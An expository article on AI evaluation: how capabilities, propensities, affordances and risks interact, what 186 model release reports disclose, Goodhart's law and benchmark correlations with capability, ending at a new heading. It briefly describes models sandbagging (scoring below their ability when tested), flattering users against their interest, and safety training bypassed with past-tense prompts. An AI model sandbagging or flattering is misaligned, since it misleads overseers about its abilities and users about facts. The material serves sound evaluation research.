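# Evaluating how AI capabilities, risks and impacts depend on one another

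## Capabilities, risks and impacts, and how they can depend on one another

AI evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence system can do, how it behaves and how it affects people. Companies evaluate their models before release, and governments, universities and independent testers also run evaluations. Most of this work is domain-by-domain evaluation, which tests and judges each category separately, without testing how the categories combine. For example, one test scores mathematical reasoning, another measures the rate of biased answers, and another assesses whether the model could help someone break into a computer network.

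Capabilities, risks and impacts often depend on one another, and evaluating them separately can then give a wrong picture of the whole, even if each result is accurate. For instance, a model's tendency to please users can change how much of its medical knowledge reaches a patient. Separate evaluation is reasonable when the categories are independent.

### Six terms and one example

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant built on a language model to draft replies to patients' written questions. A nurse reads each draft, then sends or rewrites it. One patient writes that she has had chest discomfort since yesterday, thinks it is indigestion, and asks which antacid to buy.

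A capability is what a model or system can do when it tries, or when testers make it try. The assistant has the relevant capability if it can work out from the message that the heart may be the cause and that the patient needs urgent care. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a skill ("competence") from showing it ("performance"). A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to draw it out.

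A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) similarly contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. The assistant may be able to recognise the warning signs and still go along with the patient's guess, because it tends to flatter the people it talks to, a tendency usually called sycophancy.

The two also need different mathematics. Psychologists who design exams commonly write a test-taker's chance of success on a question as

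P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the person's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little: an assistant with too little caution recommends the antacid, and one with too much sends every patient with a cold to the emergency department. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit:

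P ∝ σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ)).

Success is most likely when a model's propensity falls within a band between the two limits. Researchers pushed models from six families towards either end of four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Estimates of propensity and capability together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The test questions were deliberately easy, so that a lack of skill would not hide the propensity, and the improvement in prediction may not be as large for hard medical cases. But the result is direct evidence that a capability score leaves out something that matters for performance.

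Affordances are what a deployment lets a system do, as set by its tools, permissions, internet access and degree of supervision. The clinic decides whether the assistant can open the patient's record, search the web, or send a reply without going through the nurse. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit in a given setting. An assistant that cannot open the record will miss the patient's earlier heart trouble, even if it knows a lot about cardiology.

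A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, screening its output with a classifier, or restricting who may use it. The clinic might use a filter that blocks any reply about chest pain unless it tells the patient to seek urgent care. The distinction between safeguards and affordances is blurry, since withholding the model's permission to send replies is also a safeguard.

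Risk is the probability of a harm together with its severity. Here, that means how likely a patient having a heart attack is to stay at home because of a reply, and how bad the consequences would be. Risk depends on the clinic and its patients as well as on the model. An error rate that hardly matters in a film recommendation system could be intolerable in this one.

An impact is a change, good or bad, that has occurred in people's lives, organisations or society. If the woman stays at home and comes to harm, that is an impact. The other patients' shorter wait for an answer, now within the hour instead of two days, is also an impact.

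### What a system card covers

When a company releases a new model it often publishes a system card, a document that describes how the company tested the model and what it found. Headings differ between companies, and some match risk categories in law, but the card for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) commonly has domains like these:

| Domain | Typical test | Question |
|---|---|---|
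| General capability | Exam questions, mathematics, programming tasks | Can the model solve problems of this kind? |
| Harmful requests | Prompts for forbidden help, some in disguise | How often does the model comply? |
| Bias | Questions that differ only in the social group they mention | Do the answers change with the group? |
| Honesty and conduct | Scenarios with an opening to flatter, deceive or cheat | What does the model tend to do? |
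| Biology and chemistry | Expert questions, laboratory troubleshooting | Could the model help someone build a weapon? |
| Cyber security | Staged break-ins to computer systems | Could it find and exploit weaknesses? |
| Autonomy | Long software or research tasks | How much can it do without a person? |

The clinic would find the assistant's medical knowledge under the first heading and its tendency to flatter under the fourth, but would have to guess how often flattery spoils a correct diagnosis. It would find nothing about the effect of its own permissions and nurse, because the developer knows nothing about them.

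### Interaction effects

An interaction effect is the part of two factors' combined effect that their separate effects do not explain. In this example, factor A is a strong tendency to agree with the patient, and factor B is permission to send replies without a nurse's approval. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic, and they give the share of replies that lead to harm.

| | Nurse approves (no B) | No approval (B) |
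|---|---|---|
| Weak tendency to agree (no A) | 1% | 3% |
| Strong tendency to agree (A) | 2% | 12% |

From a starting rate of 1%, factor A alone adds one percentage point and factor B alone adds two. If the effects added up, the two together would give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. The actual rate is 12%, so the interaction is 8 percentage points, or 800 harmful replies in every 10,000. Plausibly, the nurse catches most of the agreeable mistakes, so the tendency looks nearly harmless while she is there.

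The prediction can also be made by multiplying the effects. Factor A doubles the rate and factor B triples it, so the two together would give 1 × 2 × 3 = 6%. The actual rate of 12% is twice that, and the unexplained part is 6 points instead of 8. The choice of scale can also reverse the conclusion. If the joint rate had been 5%, the factors would have reinforced each other on the additive scale, which predicts 4%, and dampened each other on the multiplicative scale, which predicts 6%. A claim that two factors interact is therefore incomplete without the scale. The additive scale probably suits a clinic that counts harmed patients, while the multiplicative scale is more natural for a chain of steps that each let through a fraction of what reaches them.

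Suppose the clinic tolerates a harm rate of up to 5%. It measures 2% for the agreeable model with the nurse in place and 3% for a less agreeable model without the nurse. Both measurements are correct, and both setups pass. The clinic then runs the agreeable model without the nurse, and the harm rate is 12%. It could have learned this beforehand only by testing that combination.

Such tests require many runs. Ten factors that can each be on or off make 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations. Interactions also need large samples, because the estimate includes the chance error of all four cells. The 8-point interaction in the example has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 4 points with 100 replies in each cell, and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

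Capabilities, risks and impacts also depend on one another in ways that a two-by-two table captures badly or not at all. Seven kinds of dependency come up repeatedly:

- With a common cause, one underlying factor such as general ability moves two scores together, though neither score affects the other.
- In a trade-off, a change that improves one trait makes another worse, as when training for a warmer tone costs accuracy.
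- Under a joint requirement, harm needs two things at once, such as one tool that reads private records and another that sends messages out.
- A trait can distort the measurement of another, so that a model with a habit of cheating gets a score that misstates its skill.
- A bottleneck between capability and impact keeps a gain from reaching anyone, for example when the assistant drafts twice as many replies and the one nurse who approves them has no more hours in her day.
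- In a feedback loop, the effects of a system come back as causes, as when one model writes the code for its successor.
- Some harms worsen one another: people who have lost trust in health information are harder to reach when the next false rumour spreads.

### Three layers, and a call for holistic evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) set out an influential way of bringing context into evaluation. They started from safety engineering, where engineers in industries that handle hazardous materials used to check each component for possible failures and treat the combined checks as an assessment of the whole plant. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued that this method fails where people and software interact with a lot of freedom. They proposed three layers of evaluation: the system's capability,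 its interaction with the people who use it, and its impact on society, the economy and the natural environment.

Weidinger and colleagues used misinformation to illustrate the three layers. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system produces false statements. The second layer concerns whether people believe those statements, which varies with the user, the application and any labels on the content. The third layer concerns effects such as a loss of trust in the media, which depend partly on whether a society has fact-checking institutions. The number of false statements is a poor guide to the other two layers, since some false content, such as a fabricated video of a cat scuba diving, will mislead almost nobody. Safeguards can also have side effects. There is evidence that labelling some items makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones, though Weidinger and colleagues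 wanted this tested again for AI-generated content.

The same paper gives an example of harm that arises only in combination. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. A filter that checked captions and pictures separately could pass both.

Weidinger and colleagues described the layers as interacting, with feedback between them, but also said that evaluators could work on each layer at a different time. Separate measurements, however accurate, may not show how the layers combine. Suppose 10% of the clinic assistant's replies are wrong, and patients act on 60% of all replies. The share of replies that are both wrong and acted upon could be anything from zero, if patients spot every error, to 10%, if the wrong replies are convincing enough that patients act on all of them. It is 6% only if whether a reply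 is wrong is unrelated to whether patients act on it. To find the actual share, someone has to measure both errors and patients' actions on the same replies.

When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI known to them in 2023, most assessed capabilities. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reported that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those figures are nearly three years old, and the shares may well have risen since.

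*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. In it, the researchers asked their field to stop working separately on established harms, such as bias and breaches of privacy, and emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons, and to assess them together. They also urged the field to "measure what matters, not what is easy to measure". Their main reason for joint work was that the communities studying these harms need much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it does not show that the harms influence one another, which the Gemini work did not set out to measure. Google DeepMind's own tests of model behaviour also fell short of the ideal the paper described, since they relied mainly on fixed benchmarks with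 automatic grading.

### The evaluation gap

The most widely backed statement of the problem comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the world. (The 2023 framework used the same words for something else, namely kinds of evaluation that nobody had yet built.)

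Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the answer by a shortcut. Second, even sound benchmark results are weak evidence of how a system will behave with real users. Third, testers cannot foresee every way in which a system will fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

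Tests tend to overstate how useful an AI system will be in practice, but they can also understate what it is able to do. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability when they were being evaluated, which is known as sandbagging. Lowering every score to correct for overstatement would therefore make some dangerous systems look safer than they are.

Bengio and colleagues take several of their examples from medicine. In some simulated settings, AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians but lacked the consistency that a clinic needs. One study of more than 300,000 real interactions found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical responses. Bengio and colleagues give no rate for these responses and no comparison with human clinicians, so the finding shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. *Benchmarked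 Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where systems with impressive scores failed to deliver practical value. Because these cases are all failures, they also don't show how common failure is. The paper proposes following the people who use a system over time and measuring what they become able to do.

When researchers trained models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment. That seems a little too pessimistic, since the researchers found these errors in a study.

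Governments and experts increasingly agree that the gap needs closing, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. How to close it depends on the cause, and dependencies cause only part of it. If the questions in a medical benchmark have leaked into a model's training data, the score itself is wrong, and new questions would fix it. New exam questions would probably not have exposed the problem with the warm models, which was how they treated the person asking. To find that problem in the clinic's assistant, a tester would have to play a worried patient who already believes the wrong answer.

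## What developers measure and report: a study of 186 model releases

System cards and other release documents are the main public record of what developers test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined how fully these documents cover seven kinds of social impact. Between July and October 2025, they collected the documents that more than 50 developers had published with 186 model releases. They added 248 sources published after release, mostly by outside researchers, and interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

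Annotators scored each release from 0 to 3 in each category. A 0 means the documents contain nothing on the subject, and a 1 means they contain only a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias. A 2 means they give a concrete result but little about the method, and a 3 means they describe the evaluation in enough detail to understand it properly. When two annotators independently scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

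The scale measures disclosure, so a developer could earn a 3 by describing a bad test thoroughly, or a 0 by running a good test and keeping the result private. Reuel and colleagues accepted this limit because nobody can judge an evaluation that its developer has not described. The study's categories are also narrower than its title suggests. They exclude effects on trust, inequality and employment, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, for which several companies have set risk thresholds.

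The table shows how many release reports scored above 0 in each category. It also shows the number of third-party entries, each of which records one model in one outside source.

| Category | Example of what a report might contain | Release reports above 0 (of 186) | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Rate of hateful or violent output | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | Cost of training the model | 86 (46%) | 164 |
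| Environmental costs | Energy use, carbon emissions | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Disparate performance | Accuracy by language or social group | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias | Stereotyped associations | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from training | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Sensitive content ranks first in both columns. Moderation labour, the work of people who label data and screen disturbing material, appears in only 8.06% of release reports. The figures for money and the environment slightly overstate what developers report, because a report could score 1 in either category by naming the chips and training time, from which a reader might estimate the financial cost or environmental impact. Developers also differ a lot. Google averaged 1.30 over fifteen releases and Meta 1.18 over eight, while xAI scored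 0 in every category for all three of its releases.

### Two averages that are hard to compare

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. The 0.77 probably includes what developers published about their own models after release, because release reports alone averaged about 0.56 across all 186 releases (0.77 for academic groups, 0.56 for companies and non-profits, and 0.36 for government bodies). The data contain roughly 200 of these later scores beside the 1,302 from release reports, and if the later scores averaged slightly above 2, the overall mean would be 0.77. Reuel and colleagues found the later reports fuller, but they often came too late to help people choose a model. For example, OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model.

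The comparison with third parties is also uneven. A release report scores 0 for any category it omits, whereas third-party entries seem to exist only where someone ran an evaluation. Counting only the categories that a release report addressed raises the developers' average to about 1.7. That is still well below the third parties' average of 2.64, but some of the remaining difference comes from how the sources were selected. Apart from leaderboards, the search for third-party work kept mainly peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers expect a description of the method.

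Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controls for the type of organisation, the country and the year. Developers' odds of a higher score were between 9 and about 100 times lower than those of third parties, again with the zeros included. The results support this disparity in six of the seven categories, although the paper describes it as holding in all seven. The exception is moderation labour, which has no third-party entries to compare with and an estimate close to zero with a very wide margin of error.

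So third parties document their tests more fully. They may not cover the field better, though, since about half of their entries (1,388 of 2,719) concern sensitive content.

### The argument from ease of measurement

A common explanation for uneven coverage is that people evaluate what is easy to evaluate. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Some properties of AI systems are much cheaper to score than others.
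2. Cost and incentives decide which evaluations people run and publish.
3. How easy a property is to score is a poor guide to how much it matters.

If all three hold, published evaluations will cover some important subjects thinly and some less important ones thoroughly.

Studying how people use a model clearly costs more than testing the model alone. Weidinger and colleagues report in their 2025 call for a science of evaluation that running HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. Older tests ran on a laptop within a few hours. But even HELM mostly requires computing time. A clinic that wants to know how 300 patients act on an assistant's advice has to recruit them, and it may have to recruit 300 more for the next model.

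Some properties are hard to measure because nobody has agreed on how to define them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard the evaluation of generative AI as a social science problem for this reason. People have to agree on what counts as bias, for example, before anyone can score it. Moderation labour is hard to measure because outsiders can't find out what a developer's contractors pay moderators by questioning the model, though the developer could disclose it.

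The claim that cost and incentives determine which evaluations people run is harder to assess, and environmental reporting is the study's best test of it. Software for estimating emissions from hardware and running time has existed for years, and developers used to publish such estimates. Reuel and colleagues date the decline in reporting from the third quarter of 2023. But when their quarterly scores are averaged by year, they fall from 1.7 in 2022 to about 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, then to 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025, which looks more like two drops than one. The mix of developers may explain part of this, since only 17 of the releases date from 2022. But Reuel and colleagues also found that the same developers reported less often and in less detail across successive releases. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely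 for its most recent release.

Measuring energy use did not become harder in those years, so ease of measurement cannot be the whole explanation. One interviewee complained that some computing providers will not reveal where their data centres are, which makes the environmental effect difficult to calculate, but there is no reason to think this problem began in 2023. An interviewee at a company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said firms would rather publish nothing than look bad. Another company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate.

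These explanations are plausible, but ten interviews are weak evidence for them. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts. Seven of the interviewees worked in the United States, and only five worked for companies. The interviewers were also supposed to show them charts of the trends before asking for the causes, which encourages people to explain a pattern even if they hadn't noticed it.

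Sensitive content fits both explanations. One interviewee thought it was easier to define than the other categories, at least within a given culture. Another said companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation. The third-party figures give some independent support to ease as an explanation, because outside researchers also concentrate on sensitive content even though they have no product to protect. This evidence is uncertain, because Reuel and colleagues searched for sensitive content with five terms and for moderation labour with two, and a single leaderboard can add many entries.

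The word "incentives" can also be used to explain any outcome. If developers report something, they had an incentive, and if they stop, they no longer had one. The claim is informative only if it predicts something, for example that reporting will rise where customers or regulators demand it, even if measurement stays difficult. If cost is the obstacle instead, reporting should rise when someone supplies a cheap tool, even if the law doesn't change. The interviewees wanted both better tools and legislation. The decline in environmental reporting suggests that tools alone would not be enough.

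Developers' incentives matter more because developers do most of the testing. According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models were internal, and some outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) list conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models. They also note that evaluators need information and skills, and companies have plenty of both.

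The remaining premise, about importance, needs a measure of importance that doesn't depend on what people already test. The study of release reports has no such measure, only one interviewee's opinion that moderation labour is of the highest importance. There is better evidence from medicine. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, describes how Blagec and colleagues compared the tasks clinicians wanted AI to help with to the benchmarks that existed. Most of the benchmarks did not match the clinicians' needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmarks at all. In this case, coverage did not match importance as the technology's users judged it.

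Harms that are easy to measure can still be serious. A chatbot that produces hate speech does real harm, and how often it does so is fairly easy to score. The argument supports only the conclusion that the amount of testing on a subject is poor evidence of how much the subject matters.

### How a cheap test becomes the standard one

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices involved in designing an evaluation: the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the method of scoring. For most of these, one option takes far fewer resources than the others, and the low-resource options go well together.

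Automatic scoring is the most influential of them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes large suites of automatically graded tasks as the main way to measure AI capabilities. A program can grade an answer only by comparing it with something, so designers prefer multiple choice, short numerical answers and code that passes or fails a set of checks. A program could check whether the clinic's assistant told the patient with chest discomfort to seek urgent care, but not whether she went.

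Automatic scoring also favours single-turn tests, in which the model answers one message. In a longer conversation, the second question depends on the first answer, so no two models face quite the same test. A fixed script avoids this, but it also removes users who react to the model's answers, such as a patient who insists that the problem must be indigestion.

Good questions take time to write, so researchers reuse them. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding by Koch and colleagues that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Reused data can contain a shortcut that nobody on the new project knows about. One model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Many of the patients in the images already had a drain, whereas a hospital would mostly want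 help with patients who don't have one yet. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

That is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines this problem in 445 articles from leading conferences and warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading when the task is only weakly linked to the concept. For example, evidence suggests that scores on a common bias benchmark may partly reflect reasoning ability.

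Competition then makes an established test hard to replace. A company that wants to show its model beats a rival's needs a score the rival also has, so a new and better test is little use in advertising if no competitor has a result on it. Good scores attract customers and investors, and Eriksson and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

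Once a score is worth that much, Goodhart's law applies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a score S is the sum of the trait the test is for, T, and everything else that raises the score, E, such as practice with the format or memorised questions:

S = T + E.

If T and E are unrelated across models, the best straight-line prediction is that a model scoring 10 points above average has a trait 10r points above average, where

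r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the models differ. With invented values of 100 for Var(T) and 25 for Var(E), r is 0.8, and a ten-point lead in score predicts an eight-point lead in the trait. If developers then start to work on the score itself, and some put far more effort into E than others, Var(E) may rise. At a Var(E) of 300, r falls to 0.25, and the same ten-point lead predicts only a 2.5-point lead in the trait. Average scores may also rise even if no model has improved in the trait the test was meant to measure.

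A likely example of E comes from 2023, when Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised answers during training. This could have happened by accident, since training data from the web can include test questions. But developers have little reason to look for it. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that developers had reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests for only 9 of 30 models.

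Goodhart's law is a tendency, and its strength depends on the easiest way to raise a score. If the questions are new and varied enough, the easiest way may be to make the model better at the task. The law also applies to reporting. If regulators rewarded high marks on the 0–3 scale, some developers would presumably write longer descriptions of the same weak tests. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicity about the gaps could lead to superficial compliance.

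### What simple tests do well

Simple benchmarks have three large advantages. They need few enough resources that a developer can run them throughout training, while it can still change the model. Another team can in principle repeat them. Every model also gets the same questions, so differences in score at least relate to the same task. Weidinger and colleagues, who want the field to move beyond static benchmarks, credit them with helping researchers to pursue shared goals. They also credit the model card, a simple standard template for documenting a model, with making it more common to report results separately for different demographic groups.

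Richer evaluations are weak on these points. Evaluators may learn a lot from an agent's week-long attempt at a messy real task, but nobody can rerun it exactly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues for such tests but concedes that people easily dismiss them as unscientific.

The benchmarks don't always have the qualities that justify using them. Eriksson and colleagues report that one group examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts to replicate the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. These faults are easy to fix, though, and aren't a reason to abandon simple tests.

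A simple test can also stand in for a more demanding one if someone has checked that the two agree. Weidinger and colleagues describe how this might work for programming assistants. A benchmark shows that the generated code runs, but monitoring after release shows that users often misunderstand it, so the developer adds a readability test to the benchmark. The developer can then check later models for this problem without repeating the monitoring.

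### Why dependencies get the least attention

All of these pressures are stronger when evaluators study how two properties affect each other, because they need to measure both on the same system, and preferably on many systems. The average release report included some information on 2.3 of the seven categories. Only 32 of the 186 reports included anything on privacy, so at most 32 could show how privacy varies with any of the other six categories, and many of those mention it only vaguely. For moderation labour, the maximum is 15.

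Third-party results do not fill this gap, even where they are plentiful. One group may have tested a model's bias through a programming interface in March, and another may have tested its privacy through the consumer app in September, after an update. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept they are measuring, so that people can compare results meaningfully. Otherwise, an apparent relation between two scores may only reflect differences in how the two groups tested.

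Simple tests are the best available tool for studying dependencies inside a model. A researcher who wants to know whether training for a warm tone affects accuracy can put thousands of questions to versions of the model with and without that training, so the large samples that interaction effects require are easy to collect. The main obstacle is that few people have a reason to run such tests. A developer gains little by publishing that improving one result in its system card made another worse.

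Cheap tests help much less when a dependency involves people or takes time to appear. Weidinger and colleagues point to medicine, where unexpected side effects often come from complicated interactions that arise when a treatment is used and are almost impossible to foresee. In the United States, an incident database for vaccines helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccination could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The risk was greatest among males aged 12 to 17, and authorities responded with a warning and an adjusted dose for that group. An average over all recipients could have hidden the problem, because the risk depended on age and sex as well as the vaccine. For AI systems, Weidinger and colleagues found too few long-term studies of users and called for monitoring after release.

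Public money could pay for work that no developer has a reason to do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publicly funded institutes, independent of the companies, that would maintain tests for frontier models and pay expert evaluators properly. This would help with the conflict of interest and some of the cost. But the proposal is for test suites "across a range of capability domains". An institute could provide these by giving each domain to a separate team, without ever measuring two domains on the same system under the same conditions.

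## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Researchers can look for dependencies between domains by running many benchmarks on the same models and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. Scores that do may share a common cause, such as general ability. If general ability raises the score on a safety benchmark, a developer can improve that score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked a large collection of safety benchmarks for this problem. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

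### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores that had a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most. This sum is called the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by their scores on it and calculated how well that ranking agreed with the ranking by capability score.

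The invented table below has five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Maths (%) | Capability score | Truthfulness (%) | Resistance to flattery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 35 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 41 | 85 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 44 | 72 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 58 | 65 |
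| 5 | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 66 | 60 |

The knowledge scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so Model 5's score of 80 becomes (80 − 60)/14.1 = 1.41. Its maths score also becomes 1.41. With two positively correlated benchmarks, the technique always gives both the same weight, 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model 5's capability score is therefore 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 2.0. The component accounts for 85% of the variance in the standardised scores. With more benchmarks the weights usually differ, and a computer has to find them.

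The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they have no overall relation. The truthfulness and capability rankings differ only in the order of Models 2 and 3, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. For resistance to flattery, Σd² is 34 and ρ is −0.7, so the more capable models tend to flatter more.

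Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 chat models with 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. It accounted for 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants.

They wrote correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787, and treated anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

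### High, low and negative correlations

The table gives a selection of the results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score reflects | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a language model grades highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer in blind votes | 62.1% |
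| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different social groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
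| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people or a stand-in grader like a model's answers, and people tend to prefer competent answers. When Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used in training, the figures hardly changed (79.8% and 61.5%).

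ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern good conduct but have opposite results. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which is a capability, while the sycophancy test measures a propensity. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction between knowledge and propensity but warned against relying on it without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments had predicted them poorly.

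A negative correlation means that the more capable models in the sample got worse safety scores. How worrying that is depends on the test. WMDP asks questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security, and Ren and colleagues counted correct answers against the model. Models that know more about other subjects tend to know more about these too, so under this scoring the correlation of −87.5% is expected. The sycophancy result is more surprising, because the scoring method doesn't guarantee that more capable models will agree with users more.

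Jailbreak results are harder to interpret because a weak model may seem resistant when it simply can't write usable instructions for a crime. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation with general capability was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. This suggests that the training developers add later greatly weakens the correlation, although the base and chat samples did not match exactly.

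The smaller correlations are uncertain. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and many of these models are related, which makes large chance correlations more likely. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs was 28.5% for chat models and −31.6% for base models. For the ambiguous BBQ questions, it was negative for chat models and positive for base models. The correlation for sycophancy was stable across the two groups, at −65.6% for base models.

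A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that scored models at random would correlate poorly with capability too. Ren and colleagues accept this, but it weakens their recommendation that researchers design safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, because designers would also have to show that such a benchmark measures something.

### How a score can mix skill with safety

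The clearest example of a mixed score in *Safetywashing* concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 70% sure of its answers is right 70% of the time. Whether calibration appears to depend on capability varies with the measure used. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

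The formula explains why. If a model always states confidence c and is right with probability p, its expected Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Lower is better. The first term measures miscalibration. The second depends only on the model's accuracy and shrinks as that accuracy rises above 50%.

An assistant that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is 80% confident and right 90% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The Brier score works for comparing calibration methods on one model whose accuracy stays the same, but across models it mostly ranks them by accuracy.

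### Whether safety tests agree with one another

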